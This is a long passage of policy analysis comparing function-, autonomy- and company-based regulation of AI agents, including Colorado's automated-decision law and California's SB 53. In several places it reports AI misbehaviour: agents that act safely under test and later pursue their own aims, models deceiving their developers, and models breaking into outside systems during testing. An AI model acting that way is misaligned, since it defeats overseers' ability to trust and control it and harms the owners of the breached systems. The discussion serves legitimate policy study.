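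The CFA Institute wants an agent's function to determine whether financial rules apply, and its autonomy to determine only how strict they are. The rules would become stricter as a system moves from assisting a customer, to advising, to acting alone. An agent that explains what a pension is would face light requirements, while one that moves a customer's pension on its own would face heavy ones.

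A more radical proposal is to regulate agents based on their autonomy. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that regulators should limit how long an agent can act without a human, whatever it is doing and however its developer built it. Osogami, who works at IBM Research in Tokyo, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, so his reasons have little to do with savers and pensions. But his proposal is the most developed account of what it would mean to regulate agents by their observed behaviour.

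### Limiting the length of a run

Current rules for advanced AI often rely on training compute. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami accepts that this measure predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well. It works less well for agents, which gain much of their ability from reasoning and searching after training. Two agents built on the same model may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A better training method can also produce the same abilities with less compute.

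Osogami finds that measuring the compute an agent uses while it runs is unworkable too. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with this kind of compute. Several people can run copies of an agent in parallel without knowing about each other. One run can store its results for the next, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. And an agent that keeps learning can turn a long chain of reasoning into a habit that takes almost no computation.

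Osogami asks whether a sequence of actions would be safe from any normal starting state, since the outcome depends on both the starting state and the actions. He also rejects the usual method in research on safe agents, which is to mark certain states of the world as dangerous and keep the agent away from them, because nobody can observe the full state of the world or list every state that might precede a catastrophe. Actions are easier to deal with, because developers design the set of actions an agent can take and the agent can record each one.

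Under Osogami's simplest rule, if experience shows that every sequence of up to T−1 actions carries very low risk, regulators may treat a sequence of T actions as low risk and allow it. Suppose agents of some type have worked for a year in runs of up to 50 actions without any sign of serious danger. The regulator could then allow 51. An agent that hadn't finished by then would have to consult a person and continue under supervision. Going from 50 actions to 1,000 in single steps would take 950 rounds of evidence. A regulator would presumably allow bigger steps, but Osogami does intend to slow the growth of autonomy.

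Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as a request to another company's software or a message to a person, and ignoring the agent's internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the regulator would look at the whole network of their actions instead of each agent's list. He has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

Before releasing an agent, a company would have to show the regulator what actions the agent can take alone, the maximum length of a run, how it measures that length, and evidence that shorter runs have been safe. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit. Different types of agent would have different limits, so one that controls machinery might get a much shorter run than one that makes pictures. Osogami admits that a malicious operator could remove the counter. The law would then have to rely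 on penalties.

The paper offers no experimental evidence for its proposal, and Osogami himself identifies part of the weakness in its central step. He warns that a dangerous agent might behave well in tests, or until some date, and only then pursue its own aims. A year of harmless short runs would look the same whether the agent was safe or waiting. His objection to measuring compute during use also applies to his own measure, since an agent that leaves notes for its next run can turn two runs of 50 actions into something close to one run of 100. Osogami thinks that having to define the menu of actions will make companies think about what is safe, which may be true, but a company could also use the menu to stretch the limit by bundling ten operations into one "action".

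The length of an agent's run is a poor guide to ordinary consumer harm. A hypothetical comparison between a rule on regulated functions and a limit of 100 actions shows why.

| What the agent does | Regulated function | Actions without a human | Function rule applies? | Action limit stops it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up 300 savings rates | None | 300 | No | Yes |
| Takes out one very expensive loan | Arranging credit | 1 | Yes | No |
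| Trades shares for a month | Managing investments | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |

The action limit interrupts the harmless search and lets the expensive loan through. It could also be disruptive. Robinhood's figures for September imply that the average agent account used its tools nearly 200 times a day. If each use counted as an action and no customer stepped in, a limit of 50 would halt the average agent several times a day. That may be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but most of the interruptions would do nothing to protect the customer's savings.

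Logs of agents' actions could still help enforce rules about functions. The Regulatory Review describes a bill, introduced by Senator Mark Warner in 2026, that would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of what they do. An investigator checking whether an agent had arranged a loan would start with those records.

### Colorado's law

Colorado has come closest to putting a use-based AI law into practice. Its first attempt, in 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that made consequential decisions about people in areas such as hiring and credit. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Lawmakers postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. Byte Back (2026) reports that critics objected to the law's breadth, the burden on businesses adopting AI and uncertainty about how to comply.

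The law also faced a court challenge from Elon Musk's company xAI, which the Justice Department moved to join in April 2026. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A federal magistrate judge then shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado's attorney general had joined a request to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might change the law before it took effect.

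Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before it applied to any decision, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new Act on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the rewrite to a bipartisan committee set up amid worries about overregulation.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when a business uses automated technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. The technology must play more than a trivial role and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants.

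The Act calls the business using the technology the deployer, even if it bought the tool from someone else. The deployer must tell people that it uses automation. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, can ask for a human with authority to reconsider the decision. Companies that sell tools for such decisions must document their intended uses and known limits for deployers. Deployers and sellers must keep records for at least three years.

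Lawmakers kept a trigger based on consequential decisions but cut the 2024 law's duties. The cuts include the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk-management programmes (Davis Polk, 2026). This is some evidence that opponents objected more to what the duties required than to the idea of regulating by use.

The new law is not purely use-based, though, because it avoids duplicating other rules by making exceptions for certain kinds of organisation. Insurers that already comply with Colorado's rules on their use of algorithms count as complying with the Act when they practise insurance. Most of the Act does not apply to health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make decisions about employment. A lender can satisfy the notice requirement by expanding the notice that federal law already requires it to send.

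The Act also exempts technology, such as a chatbot, that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. The CFA Institute asked regulators to look past a product's label, but this exception depends largely on the label. A separate Colorado law on chatbots also deals with labels. It forbids presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's service, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

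The new Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by then. The attorney general published draft rules in August and a revised draft in October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could still cause a delay, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline.

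### The argument over cost

Business groups say they need more time. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and that offer would not bind him later. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what the rules would cost.

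Some of the cost comes from particular duties. The October draft would require a business to name each source of the personal data used in a decision, including sources further up a data broker's supply chain. Crenshaw thinks many businesses could not trace them all, and that naming categories of sources should be enough.

The trigger itself creates other burdens. Under the October draft, the state would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the output was about the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it and the decision agreed with it. If a loan officer saw a low score, read the whole file and refused the loan for her own reasons, her employer would have to produce evidence that the score made no difference. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation. But the state would have trouble telling her from a loan officer who simply obeyed the score, because both would leave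 almost the same paper trail.

This kind of cost is hard to avoid in a rule about uses, because somebody has to examine each use. If a thousand landlords buy one screening tool, a rule on the tool's maker applies to one company, but a rule on screening tenants applies to a thousand landlords, most of whom will have no compliance department and all of whom must post notices and keep records.

Supporters reply that the landlords are the ones turning people away, and that the new law already makes compliance fairly cheap. Before a decision, a landlord only has to post a prominent public notice, and a detailed explanation is required only when the outcome is bad for the applicant. The tool's maker has to supply the technical information. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would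 extend this duty to companies in the middle of the chain, so a firm that builds a product on someone else's language model would have to collect the developer's documentation and pass it on. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the business 60 days to fix it before he can sue.

EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling the draft rules a positive step, but they warned that businesses could use several provisions to evade responsibility. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's notice and review requirements, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Because the Act covers businesses of every size in seven areas of life, enforcement on this scale will depend heavily on people obeying the law without being checked.

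Since neither version of the law has yet applied to anyone, the dispute cannot show whether the benefits of use-based rules justify the burden. It does suggest that regulating use does not guarantee the light burden some industry supporters seem to have expected. The state could avoid much of the tracing and record-keeping by putting the duties on fewer companies, but it would then lose the coverage of small operators that made the approach attractive.

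### The savings agent under an activity rule

The agent described earlier moves a consumer's spare cash between savings accounts and borrows when rent is due. A law might require anyone who arranges consumer loans as a business to check that the loan makes sense for the customer, and to record the check.

The bank and the general-purpose AI company would have the same duty. Either company's agent would have to notice the customer's £1,000 in savings before borrowing £200 for them at a high rate. The AI company would have this duty only when its assistant arranged a loan, so the assistant could still plan holidays without the company needing a financial licence. Supporters want this result, and it is a good one as long as the company can tell which of its assistant's thousands of daily jobs involve arranging a loan.

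Colorado's Act would cover less. It would apply to a lender that used a scoring tool to refuse the loan, but probably not to the agent that chose the loan, because the Act governs decisions that control a consumer's access to a service and excludes product recommendations. A law triggered by use can still miss the use that matters if its drafters were thinking about software that judges people rather than acts for them.

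The consumer who runs the agent at home is the hardest case, because a rule limited to businesses doesn't apply to them. Colorado's definition of a deployer likewise covers only those doing business in the state. Lawmakers could drop the business test, but then they would be requiring private people to keep compliance records on their own borrowing, mainly to protect them from themselves, and few supporters of activity rules would want that. Britain lets people make foolish investments without a licence, and it isn't clear why that should change when they use software to make them.

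A better reply is that the lender still has to obey the lending rules. It can check the consumer's income and debts and refuse a loan they can't afford. However, it may not know about the £1,000 in another bank, so it could approve a loan that is affordable but pointless. The rule on arranging loans would have caught this mistake, but the consumer would be protected only by the lending rules.

An agent that one person runs can also affect other people. The CFA Institute warns that retail investors who rely on similar models may trade in the same direction at once, especially when markets are under stress. If 100,000 people ran the same free trading agent and it sold everything on the same morning, each of them would have made a lawful decision about their own money, and a review of each person's activity separately would find nothing wrong.

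The only remaining party that could bear a duty is whoever released the model or the free software. Colorado's Act mostly exempts a developer that did not design or market its product for consequential decisions. A stricter legislature could treat supplying such software as arranging loans, but then the developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many other jobs, would need a financial licence because a stranger used a copy to arrange loans.

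## The case for regulating the companies behind agents

A rule on lending applies only when somebody lends. Some of the harm people fear from advanced AI could happen earlier, while a developer is still training or testing a model, and might not involve lending, advice or any other function that legislators have thought to regulate. This is a large part of the case for placing duties on the company that makes the model, however its customers later use it.

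Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) set out that case in detail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper and has since moved to OpenAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). The proposal would cover OpenAI. The paper is about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. These cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, and only five to ten American firms build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's concerns include systems that deceive their own developers, large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

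### Why a compute threshold ages badly

California's legislature first tried to regulate AI models. Its bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A late amendment added that the computing had to cost at least $100 million. Most supporters saw the 10²⁶ threshold as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models become dangerous at that threshold.

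Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often relies on rough proxies, but they argue that this one was already failing. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. It beat earlier models by a wide margin in mathematics and coding, and its results improved the longer it ran on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models on the same tasks and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Osogami proposed counting an agent's actions in response to this problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop using measurements of the model to decide who must obey the law.

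Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate the text it learns from. The model is under the threshold if only the first figure counts and over it if both do. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so legislators must decide whether to count the wasted work. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, it will be unclear when training ends. Two states could adopt the same threshold but answer these questions differently, and so cover different models.

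A law triggered by a dangerous property itself, such as a tendency to deceive, would be hard to apply because researchers disagree about how to measure such a tendency, and it would probably emerge during training, when a model is hardest to assess. The law would also discourage developers from looking for deception, because they would be covered only if they found it.

Some risks come from the developer rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a skilled agent that has no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has a good deal. Each model could be tolerable alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Financial regulators worry about similar combinations of activities.

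### The burden on everyone who uses AI

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based law is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write a risk-management plan and an impact assessment whenever they used AI for a decision that could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan, insurance or similar opportunities. Small businesses were exempt.

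The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could include the small choices leading up to a final one. If a company advertised a job on social media, the site's algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement, which affects who can apply. The company might then need an impact assessment for posting it. It might also need one for using a language model to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that many firms would avoid AI, or let only senior managers decide how to use it. They think this would reduce AI's economic benefits, because the benefits of a new technology often come from many people experimenting with it.

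They also think a rule on use often puts the duty on the wrong party. If training gave a model a hidden tendency to deceive, a landlord or shopkeeper who rents it has little chance of finding out. If the model defrauds its own user, the rule puts the duty on the victim. Such a rule would also require legislators to predict the important uses of systems that may create new kinds of work.

Part of this objection is to particular duties, and Colorado's new Act omits the two main burdens in the Texas bill. But a use-based law still has to cover far more people than a law on a few developers. That breadth seems justified for wrongful loan refusals, because the lender makes the decision and can change it. A use-based law is a poor way to deal with a defect that only the developer could have found.

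### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold for companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers any person or company that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on certain AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as a human. A firm that spent $2 billion on software that only reads medical scans would be exempt. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

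A spending trigger should need fewer updates because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. Legislators who know little about machine learning can also follow a change in a company's budget more easily than a change in training methods. Since the trigger leaves out start-ups, a regulator can focus its few experts on a small number of companies.

Regulators are short of experts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office earn a base salary of about $52,000 to $109,000. Comparable staff in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $241,000 to $422,000, excluding any shares. An agency that pays so much less will struggle to examine thousands of firms, and may struggle to examine even ten.

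Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer might adjust a model 40 times in a year, combine it with other software and release it under two names. If the law required a safety report for each new model, someone would have to decide which of those changes created one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or offering. Between those reports, it would also disclose major decisions, such as adopting a new kind of training likely to make its systems much more capable.

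Proponents of regulating AI developers compare them to banks and contrast them with drug makers. Once a drug is on the shelf, nothing the manufacturer does is likely to make that batch more dangerous. A bank, however, can make a safe account risky overnight by mismanaging the rest of its business. A widely used AI system is like the bank account because its safety depends on how well the developer keeps watching for new attacks and guarding its own systems.

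Spending is still a proxy, and it shares one of compute's faults. If a company became efficient enough to build a frontier system for $400 million, the sample law would no longer cover it but would still cover a wasteful rival. This fault matters less if leading companies use their savings to build even more powerful systems, but it matters a great deal if cheap systems become dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal doesn't deal with narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces, and they accept that some rules on uses and models will remain necessary. They leave open what a covered company should have to do, with possibilities ranging from publishing its safety practices, to appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear power stations do. They present the scheme as exploratory and say they could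 be mistaken.

### Harm that belongs to no regulated function

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had entered real outside systems during tests. The models weren't giving financial advice, arranging loans or treating patients, so a law triggered by those functions would not have applied, however broadly a court read it.

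Breaking into computers is already a crime, but criminal law mostly deals with people and usually acts after the damage. It sets few rules for how carefully a developer must isolate a system before testing it. A duty on the developer can require those precautions in advance, even when the system has no customers and nobody has decided what it will be used for.

A better reply is that legislators could make training and testing advanced AI a separate regulated activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law comes close to this, because it defines a kind of research before it sets the spending threshold. Bank regulation also starts with an activity, taking deposits. The break-ins are therefore a strong argument against relying on a list of familiar professions, but a weaker one against activity triggers in general. The company approach adds a size threshold and duties that can extend to everything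 the company does, including how it guards its secrets and supervises its staff.

### What the state laws require

A year after the veto, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53. It draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers choose and publish their own safety practices, and the state collects information that could help it check whether those practices work.

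*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model by the time it releases the model. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

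Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using the models internally. They must review the framework every year, and if they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why they changed it. They also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Employees who work on these risks have legal protection if they report serious dangers.

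The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has reporting duties under SB 53 but faces no fine under that clause for ignoring them.

New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. But New York has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and only Illinois requires independent audits.

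The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits don't start until 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred auditors with a financial interest in the developer and gave them access to unredacted documents. It also cut the time for reporting a critical incident to 72 hours.

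Some of the companies that these laws would cover have welcomed them, unlike MetLife, which fought its designation in court. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators and no House members voted against it, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI hopes that similar state laws will add up to a national standard. The duties are also fairly light, since much of what the laws require is publishing a safety framework and following it. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily.

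### Part model, part company

SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue then decides which of them have the heavier duties. The law therefore only partly fits Gardhouse and colleagues' description of California and New York as moving the trigger away from the technology and toward the developer. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a huge research budget would have no duties under SB 53 if all its models stayed just below the compute threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover it.

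SB 53 is therefore subject to the difficulties of measuring compute, though it resolves some of them. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as for the original run, but its definition does not mention the compute used to generate artificial training text. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

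The law's requirements are closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. Its rules on internal use, theft and whistleblowers concern the company's conduct more than the properties of one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper described this kind of hybrid as a possible step toward a trigger based wholly on the company.

A federal law might use the same mixture. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint the advocacy group published in August 2026, would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI admits that compute is an imperfect guide and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on models' abilities.

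| | Condition about the model | Condition about the company | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | Over $1 billion a year on general AI research | Left open |
| California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
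| ARI's federal blueprint | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million a year on training | Government examiners |

ARI would ask much more of developers than the states do. The federal government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with the law by following a weak one. A permanent team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each developer. Officials could halt a dangerous project immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Developers would also report quarterly on how far they had automated their own research.

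Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also each published a federal proposal, and Congress is considering several measures. The state laws may not survive. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state AI laws may be challenged under a presidential executive order.

### The first major lawsuit

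California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 16 November 2026. His office had opened an investigation in August into an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, the department announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations, Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

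California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks to hold a developer responsible for what its systems did outside any regulated profession, but it is weak evidence that company-based AI laws work. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53, and a state can use it against a company of any size. OpenAI has not been found liable.

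SB 53 might not require a developer to report every break-in by one of its models. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents, which must involve a death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that entered a stranger's database, copied a few files and hurt nobody might not meet any of these tests. The developer could still break the law if it ignored a relevant commitment in its own published framework.

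California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* describes choices the state still has to make well, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It will take at least a few years of reports to show whether the state can use this information to prevent harm.

### Small companies with capable agents

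Gardhouse and colleagues object that a law limited to large developers may miss highly capable agents that smaller companies build or deploy. An agent's risk depends partly on its tools and permissions, which don't depend on the size of the company that set it up.

Suppose a firm with ten employees rents a leading model from a large developer and connects the model to customers' bank accounts. Regulating the developer gives these customers some protection, because the developer has to test the model and can cut off the firm if it discovers abuse. But the firm decides how much money the agent can move and when it must ask for approval. None of the three state laws makes the firm responsible for those choices, since it hasn't trained a frontier model.

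The gap is wider when a small firm adapts a model it has downloaded. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer appears to depend on the computing power the company itself used, so a firm that made inexpensive changes to another company's frontier model would probably not be covered. The original developer might be covered, but it could no longer withdraw the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this objection. They say dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. If only a few firms behind the frontier had such models, a second company-based regime might work. If many did, governments might consider strict limits on who could possess a powerful model, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan put more hope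 in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

Supporters of regulating companies reply that the leading ones would still need rules of their own, because they would be the first to build systems with new abilities, and the public would need to know about those systems before cheaper copies appeared. California's legislature took a similar view in SB 53, acknowledging that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

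After a series of workshops in 2023, Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings of "frontier AI". It can mean the most advanced models at a given time, or any model above a fixed level of danger. The first group changes as the technology improves, while the second grows as more companies build models that reach that level. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their trigger for the first group, but the small-company objection is mostly about the second.

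Their evidence against compute thresholds also gives the objection some support. They report that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, which suggests that cheaper models can quickly gain the abilities of more expensive ones. But OpenAI made both models, so the example doesn't show that small companies catch up with large ones that quickly.

For catastrophic risks, the objection supports adding rules behind the frontier, but it doesn't show that rules at the frontier are useless. It is a much stronger objection to relying on company size to protect consumers, because a tiny firm's agent can empty somebody's savings account today even if it has no abilities that would worry a biosecurity expert.

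### A covered company can do uncovered work

Even a law that applies to a company may not cover most of what the company's agents do. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. When the Wall Street Journal tried an improved version in its own offices, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. SB 53 doesn't cover losses like these, even when the developer is large, because it deals with catastrophes.

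That is sensible for a vending machine, but it becomes a problem if people assume that a developer under one strict regime is adequately regulated in everything else. For example, a company could publish an excellent plan for preventing biological attacks while its AI assistant steers pensioners into unsuitable funds.

Banks may be another example. They are among the most closely supervised companies in the economy, yet the model-risk guidance that American bank regulators issued in 2026, which deals with how banks test and monitor the models they rely on, reportedly does not cover agentic AI. A bank's agent would still be subject to lending and consumer law, but if the reports are right, the bank's licence does not by itself bring the agent under the guidance that seems most relevant to it.

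### The savings agent under a company rule

Suppose again that the savings agent takes out an expensive £200 loan for a customer who has £1,000 in savings.

If a bank runs the agent, a frontier law would not cover the bank, but it would cover the outside developer that trained the model if that developer was large enough. The developer would have to assess, for example, whether the model could help with a cyberattack. The bank and its financial regulator would be responsible for whether the agent borrows sensibly.

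A general-purpose AI company that trains its own model is the natural target for company-based rules. Such rules have a practical advantage here because a single fault in the assistant could affect every subscriber, and the company could fix it for all of them at once. If 2 million subscribers each paid £15 in needless interest, they would lose £30 million in total. But no single customer would lose much, and the total is far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm. That law would not require the company to look for the fault.

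A legislature could keep the trigger and add a consumer duty, such as requiring every covered company to test whether its assistant takes out pointless loans. That would protect these subscribers, but a rival just below the size threshold could arrange the same loans without running the test. Customers' protection would therefore depend on the company's research budget, which they know nothing about.

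The consumer at home falls outside every company trigger, as they should, since they don't train frontier models or spend heavily on research. A company rule can at least reach the developer that released the model, which was difficult under a rule on arranging loans. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available for others to copy or modify, so a covered developer must publish its safety information by the time it releases the model. But the developer cannot switch off the consumer's copy afterwards, and the published information would cover weapons and cyberattacks, not whether the agent checks a savings balance before it borrows.

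## The case for combining the two, or for registering the agent

A law on arranging loans can miss a fault that only the model's developer could have found, and a law on large developers may not cover a ten-person firm whose agent empties a savings account. Some writers would therefore use both kinds of law. Others would divide the duties among the companies that supply an agent, or put the agent itself on a public register so that anyone it harms can find somebody to sue.

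### Rules that fail in different places

When American financial regulators began to prioritize rules on activities over rules on firms, three law professors objected in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019). They argued that each kind of rule covers a failure of the other and that neither can replace the other.

Rules on whole firms address risks that build up inside one company, such as those at AIG. Before the 2008 crisis, the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers used several kinds of short-term borrowing to hold mortgage securities that they couldn't sell quickly. A limit on one kind would have left them free to use the others, whereas a capital requirement applies however a firm borrows.

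Activity rules deal with many firms making the same mistake. Suppose 200 small insurers all sell a savings policy that customers can cash in at a day's notice, and all invest the premiums in the same bonds. None of them is important enough to deserve special supervision, but if customers panic, all 200 will be selling the same bonds in the same week. A rule on the policy would cover all of them. Kress and colleagues add that activity rules suit risks that arise in dealings between firms, and reduce the advantage of moving work to a company with a different licence.

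This division also applies fairly well to AI agents. If a developer trains a deceptive model and guards it badly, the problem lies in one company. But singling out any one firm would be pointless if the problem is a common practice, such as thousands of small firms letting their agents borrow without checking the customer's savings.

Finding someone to run both sets of rules is difficult. Kress and colleagues thought that activity rules could not work properly in the United States, because the power to regulate one activity is split among agencies that each supervise a different type of firm. They thought that relying on recommendations from FSOC would turn FSOC into "a glorified think tank", and they wanted a single financial stability regulator. The split is wider for general-purpose agents, since one assistant might suggest a pension fund, renew a prescription and book a flight on the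 same day, and no existing regulator oversees all three.

### Sharing duties by knowledge and control

Regulators normally expect a firm to foresee the risks of its work, take steps to control them and explain what happened if something goes wrong. Reed and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent undermines all three expectations because it chooses its own methods. Asking the agent to explain its methods afterwards doesn't help much, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that has little to do with how it reached the decision.

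The usual remedy, closer monitoring by the firm, can backfire because it creates evidence that the firm knew about a problem, whereas a firm that barely looks can plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues warn that firms will prefer not to know about a problem if they would learn of it too late to prevent harm but early enough to be liable.

They therefore want the law to take account of what each company in the supply chain contributed to a risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented. Contracts are one way to do this. The FCA already requires financial firms that outsource computer services to make sure the supplier reports serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives it access to data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist similar promises about agents, because the main risk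 is so unpredictable.

A regulator could also supervise important suppliers directly, as the UK's regime for critical third parties allows. Reed and colleagues point out that many of these suppliers are foreign, so their own governments may object. A regulator may also lack the expertise to understand the information it receives.

Reed and colleagues also propose that where the law requires reasonable care, an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A court could then ask other professionals for their opinion. They say reviewers should be able to see logs and test results while the agent is working, and may need the power to suspend it. They think only automated supervisors could do this fast enough.

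The human standard is easy to apply to a single decision but less useful for a fault that an agent repeats. A careless adviser might give bad advice to 40 customers in a year. An agent that makes the same mistake half as often per customer could still harm far more people, because it serves millions.

#### Whether anyone remains responsible

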